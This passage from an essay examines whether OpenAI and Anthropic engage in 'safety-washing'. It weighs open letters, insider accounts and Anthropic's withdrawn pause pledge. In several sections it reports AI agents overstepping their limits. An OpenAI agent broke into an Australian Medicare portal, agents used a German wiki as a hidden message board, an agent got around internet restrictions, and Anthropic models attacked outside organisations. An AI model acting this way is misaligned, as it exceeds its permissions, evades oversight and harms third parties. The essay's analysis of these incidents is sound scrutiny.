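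Executives' rewards are harder to establish. Altman told Congress that he had no equity in OpenAI and that his pay was enough for health insurance. Rude Vulture's *Open AI CEO Claimed He was Doing It Because He loves it* reports that legal proceedings later revealed an indirect stake, though it is not a strong source. The House Oversight Committee (2026) told Altman in May that it was investigating whether nonprofits' money had inflated the value of companies in which an executive or director might hold an interest. That inquiry concerns investments, so even a damning result would be little evidence of why OpenAI makes safety claims.

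### What employees say

On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day. A copy of the list saved on the first day, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

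Seventy of them added comments, and several described pressure on safety work. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, thought competition led all the companies to minimize their work on catastrophic risks. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that safety briefly gets well-intentioned attention before everyone returns to the race.

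In these comments, the signatories worry about other people's welfare, which is closer to a benevolent climate than an egoistic one, but many think competition prevents their employers from acting on that concern. If they are right, the main pressure comes from outside the company.

Blaming the race is also safer for employees than blaming their bosses, especially when their bosses have signed the letter too. The signatories include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI also published a statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agreeing that the world may one day need to pace AI development. Signing was therefore unlikely to anger senior managers at OpenAI or Anthropic, yet 267 people, almost a quarter of the first day's total, signed anonymously.

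The letter is weak evidence about safety-washing for two further reasons. Its signers are probably more worried than their colleagues, and the letter is about the speed of AI development. Someone who wants a slowdown might still approve an exaggerated page about her employer's safeguards.

In another letter, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on the use of AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, both companies were reportedly negotiating an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, so the employees were opposing a step their own employers might take. Blome and colleagues linked greenwashing to firms that demand obedience. This letter suggests that Google and OpenAI tolerate some open disagreement, but it is not evidence that they listen to employees who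 dispute a safety claim.

### What former insiders say

Some people who have left OpenAI are more critical of its leaders. Helen Toner, a former director, said in 2024 that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. She also said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). Toner had voted to remove Altman in 2023, so she was defending her own decision. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that an independent review had found that the board did not remove Altman out of concern about product safety.

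In a video deposition for the trial between Elon Musk and Altman, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that the legal department had exempted a new model from review by the company's deployment safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No", according to TechYes (2026). She also described her criticism as "completely management related". Murati later founded a rival company, Thinking Machines, but she testified under oath about a particular event, which other witnesses and documents could confirm or contradict.

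Both accounts concern what Altman told insiders, not what OpenAI told the public. They still matter for safety-washing because a board or safety committee with false information can't correct the company's public claims. Delmas and Burbano's driver of poor internal communication assumes that departments fail to share what they know. If Toner and Murati are right, some of the information Altman shared was false, so sharing more would not have been enough.

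### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, after failing to get non-public data from another health agency. It retrieved public and non-public files from the portal, which the agency Services Australia runs. OpenAI said the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

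Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| From June 19 until August 12 at the latest | Up to 54 days | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | Monitoring missed the breach |
| From August 12 at the latest until September 10 | At least 29 days | OpenAI's security team | OpenAI did not tell Australia |
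| From September 10 | Nine days | Services Australia, once it read the email | The agency did not tell the prime minister's office |

OpenAI told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*) that it discovered the breach only when it reviewed cases of unexpected behaviour by its models. If so, poor internal communication does not explain the first delay, since no department knew about the breach. The delay is better explained by a lack of monitoring that would have detected the breach sooner.

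The second delay fits the driver better. OpenAI's security team emailed an address that Services Australia has for tips from the public, and the agency did not open the message for almost 36 hours. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The security team seems to have handled a political problem without the colleagues who deal with governments.

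But Kwon gave another reason. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Even a company whose departments communicate perfectly could decide to wait for that reason. To choose between the two explanations, investigators would need to know who outside the security team had heard about the breach by late August.

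The answer would also help to classify OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, released on August 26, two weeks after the security team had recorded the Medicare breach. Australians learned of the breach only in late September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it. If the people who wrote the report did not know about the breach, information failed to reach the staff who spoke for the company, as Delmas and Burbano would predict. If they knew and left it out, selective disclosure is a better description.

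In a separate incident, researchers found that OpenAI's agents had been using a German wiki as a message board, and that the activity stopped abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down, according to Fortune (2026), which refers to an "apparent decision not to disclose" the episode. The visits don't show which employees knew or whether they told senior managers.

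There is also evidence against deliberate concealment. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, so OpenAI would have had a good chance of hiding it. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents, and says it spends more than $500,000 a day searching its records for other incidents. However, investigators were already looking at OpenAI because of the Hugging Face attack when it contacted Australia, which made staying silent riskier.

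### Inertia in young companies

Delmas and Burbano expected inertia to be strongest in large, old firms. That could apply to Google, but OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and both have grown quickly.

OpenAI changed how it handled breaches within a few months. It took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, but it told the New South Wales government within 48 hours when an agent hacked a state system around the end of September. Kwon said the company now monitored models in real time during training and would notify victims before it fully understood an incident. He blamed the earlier delay partly on the novelty of the situation. This suggests that OpenAI had lacked a suitable procedure rather than struggled to abandon an old one.

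Fast growth can still cause something similar to inertia. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests a day and its staff check all of them. If it grows to 10,000 runs a day and staff still check 1,000, the share checked falls from 100 percent to 10 percent. The company's statement that "we monitor our tests closely" becomes misleading, although nobody has changed the procedure or the statement. This can happen at a company of any age, so a better version of the hypothesis for AI developers would compare how fast a company's safety procedures grow with how fast its operations do.

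An older promise by OpenAI shows how hard it is to identify inertia. In July 2023 the company said that over four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team doing this research in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had left. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the promised share. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He moved to Anthropic and later signed "Pacing the Frontier".

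Executives can reassign computing power much faster than a manufacturer can rebuild a factory, so slow routines explain this poorly. The chips that safety researchers need can also train and run products, and if Leike was right, OpenAI's leaders prioritized other things over safety research.

In October 2026 Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to improve alignment, meaning how well models do what people intend, had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". The 2023 promise was for 20 percent of only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, so a smaller percentage of today's total could be a larger amount. If OpenAI had 100 units then and has 1,000 now, it promised 20 units, while 12 percent of today's total would be 120. OpenAI could thus be using far more computing power for alignment than it promised, several years after it disbanded the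 team. The comparison also depends on what counts as alignment, since work that makes a chatbot follow instructions better improves the product as well as its safety.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks from its models. PC Gamer reports that the original version, from September 2023, said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risks acceptable.

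In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 and dropped the pause commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Anthropic had expected to be able to tell when a model became dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.
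- **Politics.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer. It now thinks they care more about competitiveness and economic growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organization, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it could have made the future safeguards easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Instead, it now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and promises to grade its progress publicly.

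### Why did Anthropic change the policy?

Present bias is one possible explanation. Like the manager's postponed clean-up, a pause may look worthwhile when it is years away and too expensive once it is close. Anthropic's original policy left the safeguards for its most dangerous future models largely undefined, so the company made a promise before working out the hardest and most expensive part.

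However, Anthropic did introduce stricter safeguards in May 2025, when its policy called for them. This was a fairly easy test, because Anthropic says their cost was reasonable. Another objection to the present bias explanation is that the bias should have the greatest effect when the cost is immediate, and Anthropic says it revised the policy before reaching the higher levels. This objection is weak, because Anthropic admits that some models had clearly approached its thresholds.

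Competition is another explanation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a description of declining safety standards as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each thinks it is better off not doing so. Suppose pausing is worth 20 to a developer if its rivals pause too, and −15 if it pauses alone. If the developer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its rivals will join, the expected value of pausing is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 15 = 6. If its estimate falls to 30 percent, the expected value is 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 15 = −4.5, and even a patient, unbiased developer would drop its pledge.

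Anthropic's new division between its own plans and its advice for the industry fits this explanation. But Anthropic says it recognized when it wrote the original policy that one company might be unable to provide the most demanding safeguards alone, and it hoped governments would help by the time it needed them. That help had not come by 2026, but by this account Anthropic had known about the difficulty from the start.

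The third explanation is that Anthropic changed its judgement because its tests were more inconclusive than it had expected. A rule that depends on crossing a threshold works badly if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. That would be a good reason to rewrite the threshold but a weaker reason to drop the pause, because a cautious company could also treat an unclear result as a reason to stop. Anthropic says it did treat unclear results cautiously, by introducing the relevant safeguards.

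Optimistic bias fits the record at least as well as present bias. Anthropic's 2023 plan depended on other companies and governments responding as it hoped, and only some did. A single case doesn't establish a bias, though, because Anthropic could have judged the odds correctly and still been disappointed.

The three main explanations have different implications for Anthropic's internal records and for what it would do if rivals agreed to a binding pause.

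| Explanation | What internal records from before the revision should show | What Anthropic should do if its rivals accept a binding pause |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Estimates of risks and costs hardly changed, but objections grew as a pause came closer | Look for reasons to start the pause later |
| Competition | Managers worried about rivals' releases and lost customers | Restore its pledge |
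| Changed judgement | New findings about tests or safeguards came before the decision | Join only if the agreement avoids the thresholds it found unworkable |

Amodei's signature on "Pacing the Frontier" slightly supports the competition explanation, because the signatories want a way for all developers to slow down together. But a chief executive who never wanted to pause could also sign, since the statement does not require his company to slow down. Both explanations can also be true, since a company that is losing faith in its tests may give up a burdensome promise more readily when its rivals are catching up.

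### Is an open revision safety-washing?

Under the 2011 definition, translated to safety, a firm is safety-washing if it performs poorly on safety and communicates positively about it. Breaking or withdrawing a promise doesn't by itself count. Anthropic withdrew a pledge, but whether its praise for its own policy was safety-washing, before or after February 2026, depends on whether its safeguards are poor.

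The revision looks better when judged as decoupling, since an open withdrawal leaves no promise to break. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues on these grounds that officially breaking a commitment has more integrity than silently breaking it later or changing the policy just before a release. This is a fair defence of the announcement, but it doesn't address the two and a half years in which Anthropic benefited from the pledge, and anyone who took a job there because of it can't get that time back.

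How firm the pledge had seemed therefore matters a great deal. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy, including if rivals did not make similar commitments. Yet one critic says employees told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. If the critic remembers correctly, staff gave outsiders a stronger promise than the written one, perhaps because they believed it themselves.

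The announcement also explains Anthropic's reasons more clearly than what the company gave up. It says the new goals are not "hard commitments" and that some old safeguards might prove impossible, but it never uses the word "pause". A reader who didn't know the earlier versions could miss the most important change. This is a mild form of selective disclosure, because the old and new policies are both public.

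### One release at a time

Developers usually assess each model before releasing it, which could encourage narrow framing. Managers who approve each release separately might never consider whether they would accept the combined risk. For example, if a company accepts a 1 percent chance of a serious accident for each of 20 releases, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 18 percent.

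Reviewing models one by one is narrow framing only if nobody also adds up the risks. Anthropic's new policy partly does this by requiring reports every three to six months that assess the overall level of risk from its models. The policy also compares the company's safeguards with those it recommends for the industry. Anthropic therefore widened its view of risk in the same revision that dropped the pause. The policy requires outside experts to review the reports only in certain circumstances, which Anthropic said did not yet apply to its current models.

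A developer that thinks of safety mainly as a question about releases may also give too little thought to whether its internal tests are safe to run. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI failed to notice the breach for weeks, which is consistent with this explanation but equally consistent with a deliberate decision to save money on monitoring.

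### Pauses, a shelved model and admissions

OpenAI and Anthropic have also made immediate sacrifices for safety. Altman said the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI said it had halted some training of its latest models for two weeks. It paused training again in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

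A pause costs money now and brings most of its benefits later, so a strongly present-biased manager should tend to avoid it. But with the bias used in the earlier example, she would still pause if she expected the later benefits to be at least 1.67 times the cost. After a public attack, a pause also brings immediate benefits, because it could prevent another breach within weeks that might lead to lawsuits and lost customers. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI's leaders can put safety ahead of speed when the danger is obvious and present bias matters least.

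The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat stronger evidence. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model, planned for release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. OpenAI found the problem before any customer could complain, and it gave up income from a finished model while preparing to sell shares to the public. But recent scandals had made a faulty release unusually risky, so a purely self-interested company might have made the same choice.

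These decisions affect safety performance, which the 2011 framework treats as given. A developer that delays a dangerous model has acted more safely, whatever it says about itself. It can still exaggerate its other safeguards and advertise the delay. But a delay requires a greater sacrifice than a statement of values, so it is better evidence that the company means what it says.

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. This damaging admission may have reflected an honest culture. Anthropic may also have expected someone else to find the breaches, or judged that they would attract less criticism so soon after OpenAI's announcement.

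The admission weakens explanations based on a fault specific to OpenAI. Two companies with different leaders failed to notice for weeks or months that their models had attacked outsiders. Shared causes, such as inadequate monitoring tools and pressure to test new models quickly, are more likely. Anthropic later searched hundreds of millions of records for similar breaches of Australian government websites and told the inquiry that it had found none. OpenAI is also searching its records back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily check either company's results.

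### Can anyone measure the executives' biases?

Nobody appears to have measured optimistic bias, narrow framing or hyperbolic discounting among executives at frontier AI developers. Colleagues' complaints about Altman concern his honesty, and a dishonest manager may still judge risks well. Company decisions are also poor evidence of how one person thinks, because boards, investors and lawyers influence them.

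The usual methods of studying overconfidence would work badly for frontier AI developers. The stock-option measure requires a market price for the shares, which OpenAI and Anthropic have lacked as private companies. Scoring the optimism of company reports would be as circular as it is in studies of greenwashing, and there are too few frontier developers for a statistical comparison.

A better approach is to compare managers' forecasts with the results. Anthropic has promised to grade its progress on the goals in its safety roadmap. Researchers could make this comparison if the company also recorded beforehand how likely its managers thought they were to meet each goal on time. Managers who gave 40 goals an 80 percent chance each should meet about 32. If they met only 20, and again fell far short on the next set, optimism would be a plausible explanation, provided that someone outside the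 company did the grading.
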